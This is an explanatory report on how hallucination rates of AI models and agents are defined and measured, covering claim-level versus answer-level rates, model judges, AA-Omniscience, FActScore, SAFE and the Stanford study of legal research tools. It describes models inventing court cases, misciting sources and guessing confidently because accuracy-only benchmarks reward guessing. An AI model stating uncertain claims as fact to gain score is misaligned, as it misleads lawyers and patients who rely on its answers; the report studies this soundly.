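# Measuring how often AI agents state falsehoods in law, medicine and other high-stakes work

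## What is counted as a false statement, and how a rate is computed

Language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text from enormous collections of documents. They answer questions fluently, but some of what they write is false, such as a court decision that no court handed down or a drug dose that no guideline recommends. These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term for overconfident, plausible falsehoods, which they caution are fundamentally different from hallucinations in people.

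An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses tools, such as web search or a legal database, before it answers. Search helps, but an agent can still misread a page or rely on one that is wrong. These errors matter more in high-stakes domains such as law, medicine and finance, where acting on a false statement can do serious harm. For example, a client can miss a deadline or a patient can get the wrong drug.

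To compute a hallucination rate, evaluators must decide which statements count as hallucinations, what to divide their number by, and who judges the statements. Two careful measurements of the same system can differ widely because the evaluators made these choices differently.

### Five statements in one answer

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer asks a legal research agent about a worker who wants to recover unpaid overtime under US federal law. The agent replies with five statements and gives a source for four of them.

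| Statement | Source the agent cites | True? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employees earn one and a half times their regular rate beyond 40 hours a week | Section 207 of title 29 of the US Code | Yes | Yes |
| A worker has five years to sue | A law firm's web page, which does give five years | No. The limit is two years, or three for willful violations | Yes |
| An employer may not punish a worker for filing a complaint | *Marrow v. Tidewater Cold Storage*, a case that does not exist | Yes | There is no source |
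| A worker who wins can recover double the unpaid wages | Section 207, which sets overtime pay and does not deal with damages | Yes, under section 216 | No |
| Most employers who underpay overtime know they are doing it | None | Nobody can check | There is no source |

Factuality is whether a claim is true of the world. By that standard, the answer contains one definite error, the five-year deadline. Groundedness is whether a given source supports the claim, whether or not the source is right. The deadline is grounded because the law firm's page gives five years. The statements about retaliation and double wages are legally correct, but they fail the groundedness test.

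The invented case is a reference failure, which means the cited source does not exist or the citation misidentifies it. The misuse of section 207 is a content failure, which means the source exists but does not support the claim. A lawyer can find a reference failure by looking up the case name, but someone has to read the source to find a content failure.

The statement about what employers know causes a different sort of trouble. A claim, in the sense that most of this research needs, is a single factual statement that a checker can take out of a longer answer and verify. (Cutting a long answer into claims is a problem of its own.) Nobody can verify what most underpaying employers know, so a strict definition excludes the sentence altogether. A cautious researcher might count it as a hallucination anyway, because the agent presented it as fact with nothing behind it. The rate for this one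 answer then depends on two choices:

| What counts as a hallucination | Uncheckable statement left out | Uncheckable statement counted as a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| False | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Without support in the cited source | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| False or without support | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

No single row should be treated as the real rate. A test of groundedness passes the wrong deadline, which is the most dangerous statement in the answer, and a test of factuality passes the invented case, which could badly embarrass the lawyer in court. The broadest definition, a factual statement that is false or lacks the support it needs, catches both errors and gives the highest rates. But it counts a wrong deadline and a misplaced section number equally, and no rate of this kind shows how much harm each error would do.

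Researchers also differ on what counts as a false statement. Kalai and colleagues judge factuality by the whole answer, and their analysis covers any output that contains one or more plausible falsehoods. They mention a common alternative definition, which is text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Taxonomies often separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. As an example of the intrinsic kind, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3.

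### Rates per claim and rates per answer

The percentages above are claim-level rates, meaning the share of checked claims that are hallucinations. A response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination, so the overtime answer counts as one bad answer in every row of the table, whether it contains one hallucination or four.

Suppose an agent writes ten answers with five claims each, and ten of the fifty claims are false. The claim-level rate is 20%. If two answers contain all ten errors, the response-level rate is also 20%. If each answer contains one error, the response-level rate is 100%. The claim-level rate is the same in both cases, but a lawyer would want to know which one occurred, because eight answers are safe to use in the first case and none are in the second.

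The gap between the per-claim and response-level error rates also grows with the length of the answer. If each claim is independently false with probability *p*, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 2% per claim, a five-claim answer has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a forty-claim research memo has about a 55% chance. Real errors probably cluster, since one misread statute can make several sentences false, and this lowers the response-level rate. Still, a company can truthfully report a 2% error rate per claim even if more than half of its product's long reports contain a false statement.

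### When a model gives the verdicts

Checking claims by hand is slow, and in law or medicine it takes an expert. Many studies therefore use a language model, with or without search, to decide whether a claim is a hallucination. This report calls that model a judge. Researchers test the judge against human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same claims.

Imagine 1,000 claims with both kinds of verdict. The numbers are invented.

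| | People: hallucination | People: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the claim | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Judge passes the claim | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of claims that are hallucinations, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%, if the human labels are right. Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of hallucinations that the judge flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of sound claims that the judge passes (810 of 900, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations (80 of 170, or 47%).

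More than half of this judge's flags are wrong, even though its accuracy sounds respectable. Sound claims outnumber hallucinations nine to one, so even a small error rate on sound claims produces many false alarms. A study that reported only the judge's flags would put the hallucination rate at 17% when the true rate is 10%, though one can correct for this using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The problem gets worse as models improve. If only ten of 1,000 claims are hallucinations, the same judge will flag about eight of them plus 99 sound claims, giving a reported rate of nearly 11% when the true rate is 1%.

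Raw agreement can be misleading when few claims are false. In the table, the judge and the people agree on 890 of 1,000 claims, or 89%, but a judge that passed every claim would agree with the people on 900. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It subtracts the chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. The judge flags 17% of claims and the people flag 10%, so by chance they would agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of claims. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what a judge that passed every claim would get.

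Kappa can also measure how much two people agree. If two lawyers often disagree about whether a case supports a proposition, the labels of either one are a weak standard for judging a machine.

### Abstention and the denominator

A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that it does not know. Anyone computing a rate must decide how to count abstentions in the fraction. The clearest example is AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025.

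*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped those that were too easy or too vague. Each question has one short, exact answer, so every reply counts as one claim, and the claim-level and response-level rates are the same.

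Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives models no search tool or documents, so it measures what a model remembers and whether it recognizes what it doesn't know, which is only part of what an agent does. The company defends this approach by arguing that an agent has to know what to search for. Its example is a model that looks up "Multi Client Persistence" when the user's abbreviation MCP plainly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

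Before each question, the model gets an instruction to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge then gives the reply one of four grades. In one question, the model must give the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model cannot be certain without a reliable source counts as not attempted.

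Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. Jackson and colleagues compute three figures from them:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it can be very different from the share of all answers that are wrong.

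Take a model from September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with a hallucination rate of 72.6% and answers attempted on 93.4% of questions. The model failed to give a fully correct answer on 32.8% of questions, and 72.6% of 32.8% is 23.8%. The whole distribution follows:

| Outcome | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% |
| Incorrect | 23.8% |
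| Partially correct | 2.4% |
| Not attempted | 6.6% |

The model was wrong on 23.8% of all questions and 25.5% of those it attempted. Both figures, and the 72.6%, are based on the same wrong answers.

Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had 65.4% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which means it answered 22.0% of all questions wrong. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher, but the share of all questions it answered wrong was less than two points higher. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, and its right and wrong answers increased by nearly the same amount, which is why Artificial Analysis found the two models level on the index.

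A model's hallucination rate can rise without the model making more mistakes. Suppose it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 25 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it still makes 25 mistakes, but now out of 30 questions not answered correctly, so the rate rises to 83%.

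Conversely, the hallucination rate can favor models that answer few questions correctly, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. The index is meant to guard against this by rewarding correct answers, but it does so only partly. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that always abstained would score 0. At launch, that would have placed it fourth of 36, because only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% but an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

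Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for this version and warns against comparing it directly with the original. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch of version 1.1, with an index of 48 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Claude Fable 5.2, with an index of 67 and 79% accuracy. Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that it answered about 12% of all questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

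The lowest hallucination rate on the same page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Carbon first on AA-Omniscience in late October, so it is not a tiny model that gets a low rate just by abstaining. Whatever its exact accuracy, a rate of 4% means that it answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, about a third of the share for Fable 5.2. Carbon may well be the safer choice for a user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer, even though it is lower on the main ranking.

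These figures also depend on the model used as the judge. Jackson and colleagues first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it matched manual human grading more closely than the other models they tried. Their description of that choice gives no sensitivity or specificity. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also because it agreed with human judgment. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point and one rose by 2.7 points, but the same update changed the grading of several other tests, so the effect on hallucination rates alone is unclear. Matching a short reply to a reference answer is among the easiest tasks for a judge, and the reference answers may be less reliable than the judging. For version 1.1 the company revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, so some replies marked incorrect in the first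 version were presumably acceptable.

### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers because of an argument that Kalai and colleagues made two months before its release. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to end up with the one that guesses.

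OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table below can be calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
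| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly ahead, even though o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. It is weak evidence that scoring causes guessing, since the two models differ in many other ways.

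Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, so that a confident error scores lower than an admission of ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, then a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when *q* exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With the Omniscience Index's penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. That seems lenient for high-stakes work, since a patient asking about a drug dose would probably want a threshold nearer 90%, which corresponds to a penalty of 9.

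Besides guessing, Kalai and colleagues also attribute false statements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of such arbitrary facts that a model gets wrong just after pretraining is at least the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It could still abstain, and later training could teach it to, but they argue that the benchmarks discourage abstaining.

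Some direct evidence suggests that the incentive works as they describe. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models during training for replying "I don't know" and varied the size of the reward. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments include a set of mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check, and the result is less certain to carry over to questions about case law.

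Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests will change little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this in its overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination 5%. Another 10% goes to HLE-Diamond, a hard general exam that scores answers as right or wrong.

All of this assumes a fixed list of questions, which makes every abstention visible. A legal memo or a discharge summary has no such list. An agent that is unsure about a filing deadline can leave it out of the memo. The lawyer then still does not know when to file, but the claim-level rate does not count the omission. If the agent would have stated the wrong deadline, leaving it out even improves the rate.

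## Checking a long answer claim by claim: FActScore and SAFE

A biography or a legal memo has no answer key, so the claims to check have to come from the text itself. To measure the error rate, most researchers now break the text into short statements, check each one separately and report the share that pass. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this method with biographies.

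### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues picked 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. The first two were OpenAI models, and PerplexityAI combined a language model with web search. InstructGPT then split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators marked each atomic fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to label this way, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

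The score for a single biography *y* is

*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that Wikipedia supports) / (all claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers, so abstentions are excluded. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a claim-level hallucination rate. The score measures whether Wikipedia supports the claims, which is a proxy for whether they are true. Min and colleagues say the formula makes sense only if nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but case law does not, because courts disagree and overrule each other. Medical answers fail the second condition, because a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong approval date.

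InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Irrelevant claims count as errors in these scores. Recalculating from the published label counts without those claims gives about 49%, 65% and 85%, and PerplexityAI's error rate falls from 28.5% to under 15%. Neither version is obviously right, because some irrelevant claims were digressions copied from search results and others elaborated on an earlier falsehood.

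"Not supported" also covers more than falsehood. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because it didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true. Five were matters of opinion, and three were annotators' mistakes.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic judge. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to use them to label each claim true or false. Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, which is the difference between the judge's overall score and the human score when the best version of the judge is chosen for each system. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another, which used ChatGPT to judge the claims,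 was off by only 0.8 points for PerplexityAI but scored the other two systems 5 to 7 points too high.

The ChatGPT judge was the more accurate of the two on individual claims. But most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, while the other judge's mistakes tended to cancel out in the total. A judge can therefore get a model's total nearly right without reliably identifying which claims are wrong.

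### SAFE: the same idea with Google Search

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this method misses. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore counts it as unsupported because it appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. If the extracted claim reads "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the judge can't identify the film to look it up.

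Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled both problems in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model carries out each step:

1. It splits the answer into individual claims, using a lightly adapted version of FActScore's instructions.
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, so that "the film" becomes *The Devil's Advocate*.
3. It decides whether the claim is relevant to the question and drops it if not.
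4. It writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, five times by default.
5. It reasons over everything it has retrieved and decides whether the results support the claim.

To go with SAFE, the team had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics that call for long answers. They also proposed a score, F1@K, that penalizes short answers. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, of which the search results support *S*, and let *K* be the number of supported claims that earns full marks for completeness. Then:

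- Precision: *P* = *S* / *n*
- Recall: *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

Precision and recall here describe the answer, not the judge. With *K* set at 40, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.40. An answer with fifty claims, ten of them unsupported, scores 0.89. If *K* is 10, the short answer scores higher, 1.00 to 0.89. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets *K* at the median number of claims the tested models produced in a given domain, so a model's score depends partly on how many claims the other models make.

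F1@K deals only partly with omissions. It counts all supported claims equally, whether or not the reader needed them, so a memo that leaves out the filing deadline can recover the lost credit by including any other true claim. It also rewards length, and longer answers tend to be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were supported, against 90.5% at about 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model exhausts its more reliable knowledge and then adds claims it is more likely to get wrong.

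### How SAFE compared with people

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies, which human annotators had already labeled. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of the claims. The Decoder reported that in a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right in 76 cases, the annotators right in 19 and both wrong in five. The researchers described this as superhuman performance.

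The comparison was uneven, however, because the annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search Google. In many of the cases where SAFE was judged right and the annotators wrong, Wikipedia may have left out the relevant fact. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The comparison did not include professional fact-checkers, lawyers or doctors.

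Zhao and colleagues later ran a fairer test. Three annotators with full access to the internet labeled 786 claims from the biography task, and their majority verdict served as the standard. SAFE matched it on 84.5% of claims and FActScore's automatic judge on 70.0%. Wei and colleagues' results implied an accuracy of about 93% for SAFE, if their 100 disagreements were typical and SAFE was right wherever it agreed with the earlier annotators. Zhao and colleagues' own, simpler method did best, at 89.3%. It checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that fail there. SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and it took 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer.

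### One sentence, four error rates

All these figures depend on the first step, splitting the text into claims. Suppose a medical agent writes, "Healthy adults can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen a day, and the antidote for an overdose is naloxone." The dose is right, but the antidote is dangerously wrong, because naloxone reverses opioid overdoses and the treatment for an acetaminophen overdose is acetylcysteine.

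| What the extractor does | Claims it produces | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps two complete claims | Healthy adults can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen a day. The antidote for an acetaminophen overdose is naloxone. | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Splits too finely | Acetaminophen is a drug. Healthy adults can take acetaminophen. Healthy adults can take up to 4 grams of it a day. An acetaminophen overdose has an antidote. That antidote is naloxone. | 1 of 5 (20%) |
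| Loses "healthy adults" | People can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen a day. The antidote for an acetaminophen overdose is naloxone. | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Loses the drug in the second half | Healthy adults can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen a day. The antidote for an overdose is naloxone. | 0 of 2 (0%) |

In the third row, the extractor introduces an error, since 4 grams is too much for a small child. In the last row, it hides an existing error, because a judge that searches for an overdose antidote will find many pages about naloxone and opioids.

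Real extractors differ widely in how many claims they get from the same text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages for one set of biographies that range from 20.2 claims per biography with one method to 32.9 with another. Five false claims would give an error rate of about 25% by the first count and 15% by the second. There is also no natural place to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that a sentence about California's plastic bag ban can eventually yield the claim "California exists".

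Splitting an answer into too few claims also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring one, in which the judge treats a statement with several parts as a single claim and accepts it when the evidence supports only some of the parts.

### Attempts to repair the extraction step

Song and colleagues found several faults in SAFE. It extracted opinions and personal anecdotes that nobody could check, and it produced overlapping claims. For example, it split a single remark about a Napoleonic museum into four claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Its relevance check also removed 11% of 211 claims from five texts, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

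Song and colleagues' replacement, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could verify. It reads each sentence together with the ones around it, so it can fill in names and dates without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, the raters had instructions to favor lists with little uncheckable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. The researchers also ran SAFE without its relevance check to save money.

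Metropolitansky and Larson, at Microsoft, then tested these extractors alongside their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They used GPT-4o for all of the extraction and most of the grading. The last row of the table combines two categories from their results.

| | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that follow from the original text | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
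| Checkable information captured | 87.4% | 56.1% | 87.6% |
| Uncheckable information kept out | 26.2% | 96.9% | 88.8% |
| Claims whose verdict changed when missing context was restored | 12.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |

VeriScore fixed SAFE's problem of extracting everything, but it missed nearly half of the verifiable content, so any false statements in that half would never be checked. Claimify does better by handling ambiguity explicitly. It first removes whatever can't be verified, then looks for wording with more than one reading. It splits a sentence into claims only if the context shows which reading is meant, and otherwise discards the whole sentence. This avoids checking the wrong reading, but a discarded sentence about a drug interaction can still mislead a patient, and the count doesn't include it.

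The last row is the most worrying for high-stakes work. With every method, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight, although some of those changes probably occurred because the second search found different pages. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a podcast guest supports government regulations in a discussion of electric vehicles. The shortened claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", can look false if Smith opposes regulating AI. *DnDScore* (2024) instead gives the judge both the short claim and a version with its context, which changes some of the verdicts.

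Researchers are still working out how to split an answer into claims. *TriQua* (2026) lists missing context and excessive splitting among the typical errors, and proposes a new unit to count. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses an older tool, VeriScore, as its main measure, and runs it with GPT-5.

### What search snippets leave out

The judge may get even a perfectly extracted claim wrong if it has too little evidence. SAFE's search service returns titles and short snippets from Google's results, not full pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, warn that SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Their own judge opens the full documents. Reading the full document matters a lot for legal and medical claims, since an exception to a rule may come many pages after the rule.

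Song and colleagues measured how often search snippets let people judge whether a claim is true. Annotators compared 320 claims with up to ten search results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left about 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported", so most of the claims it counts against a model have not been shown to be false.

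Reading full pages might not have helped much. Song and colleagues read the pages behind the snippets for 15 of the undecided claims and could settle only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching turned up only weak evidence against one of the remaining twelve. But these claims came without citations. When an agent names the case or guideline it relies on, a judge at least knows which document to open.

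### About 1% error on familiar topics

By August 2025 the measured error on LongFact was close to zero. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives these claim-level rates for models without web search:

| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| o3 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

With web search, GPT-5's reasoning version had hallucination rates between 0.7% and 1.0% on all three sets, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI emphasized the improvement over o3, but the older GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5 on LongFact. Fan and colleagues still cited the rate of about 1% in 2026 as evidence that the test had become too easy for models.

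These rates come from a different method than SAFE. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser, marking each true, false or unsure. ChatGPT's 42% error rate in 2023 came from people who checked claims using only Wikipedia, so the drop to 2.8% reflects a change of method as well as better models.

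The topics were also easy. Fan and colleagues note that LongFact's subjects tend to have extensive coverage online, and everyone in the FActScore set has a Wikipedia page. Even within that set, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A question about a little-used state statute is probably more like a question about one of the obscure people.

GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims in Min and colleagues' test. If 1% of claims were false, about 46% of answers that long would contain at least one false claim. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Zhao and colleagues found to be nearly true of GPT-4o's biographies. An error made the next claim only slightly more likely to be wrong and had no measurable effect on the claims after that.

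## Commercial legal research tools graded by hand: the Stanford study

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models from 2023 on randomly chosen US federal cases and measured hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The models answered from memory, without a search tool or legal database. All four researchers then took part in a second study, led from Stanford, of commercial products that do search a legal database. People with legal training graded every answer by hand, which avoided the errors that come from using a language model as the grader but limited the test to about 200 questions per product.

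### Two ways to label answers about court cases

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and wrote fourteen kinds of question about them. For nine kinds, databases hold the answer, such as which court decided the case, who wrote the majority opinion, or whether the court affirmed or reversed. The researchers compared each reply with the record and counted a mismatch as a hallucination. They counted abstentions, which were rare, as sound answers.

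Databases do not record a case's central holding, the legal rule that later courts take from it, in a form that a program can compare with a model's answer. For the question about the holding and four similar ones, Dahl and colleagues looked for contradictions instead, which requires no reference answer because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. They asked the model each question twice, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and GPT-4 judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. The researchers labeled some of the pairs themselves and found GPT-4 about as reliable as a person at this task.

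Checking for contradictions misses any mistake that the model repeats. GPT-4 tended to reply that a lawsuit ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases go back to a lower court afterward. Because it gave this answer consistently, its measured hallucination rate on that question was low. Dahl and colleagues therefore present their contradiction rates as lower bounds, and for central holdings they put the bound at 63% or more.

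A contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so if 63% of pairs contradict each other, as few as 32% of the individual answers may be wrong. A lawyer who asks a question once cares about the error rate for individual answers. The range of 58% to 88% avoids this problem because it comes only from the nine questions with recorded answers.

In a separate test, Dahl and colleagues asked models about dissents that judges never wrote and about the overruling of cases that still stand. Llama 2 did best, partly because of the scoring rules. It often replied, wrongly, that the case or the justice did not exist, and the researchers counted this as a successful rejection of the false premise.

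### 202 questions for Lexis and Westlaw

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as the remedy. The product first searches a database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that the technique cut hallucinations to nearly zero. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put these promises to the test, and the 2025 journal version gives the full counts. They tested four systems:

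- Lexis+ AI, which searches LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary
- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product that searches Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations
- Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, which searches only practice guides by the company's own lawyers
- GPT-4 without any search, for comparison

The researchers preregistered the study by filing their questions with an outside registry before running them. This kept them from choosing questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong. They had tried one of the 202 questions before registering, and they reworded a few others afterward. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

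| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can private plaintiffs in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | What year did a New York court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

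Forty of the questions came word for word from a bar exam course and an existing legal benchmark. The researchers wrote or adapted the rest. Many concerned points of law that appeals courts disagreed on or that had recently changed.

### From an answer to a label

A grader first labels each response correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement makes the whole response incorrect, whether or not the statement matters to the question. If the tool declines to answer or gives only irrelevant information, the response is a refusal. Any other response counts as correct, even if it gives only part of what the user needed.

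If the answer is correct, the grader then checks its citations. The answer is grounded if applicable legal sources support its key statements, misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support them, and ungrounded if a key statement has no citation. This definition of groundedness is stricter than the usual one. An answer that accurately repeats a case from the wrong state is misgrounded, because that case is not the governing law.

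Magesh and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call it accurate if it is correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded.

One of Westlaw's answers, for example, cited *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 decision about the online game *Second Life*, and stated that the court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created or owned there. The case is real and the citation is correct, but the court was describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant and the company that ran the game, and did not take that position itself.

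Magesh and colleagues list this answer as a hallucination. It fails the first step of their rubric because the statement about the court is false, so the grader doesn't check the citations. The other three rows below are hypothetical answers that graders would treat differently.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court recognized players' intellectual property rights, citing *Bragg* (the real answer) | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
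| US copyright law protects original works, citing *Bragg* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| US copyright law protects original works, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Linden announced that it would recognize players' rights, citing *Bragg* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |

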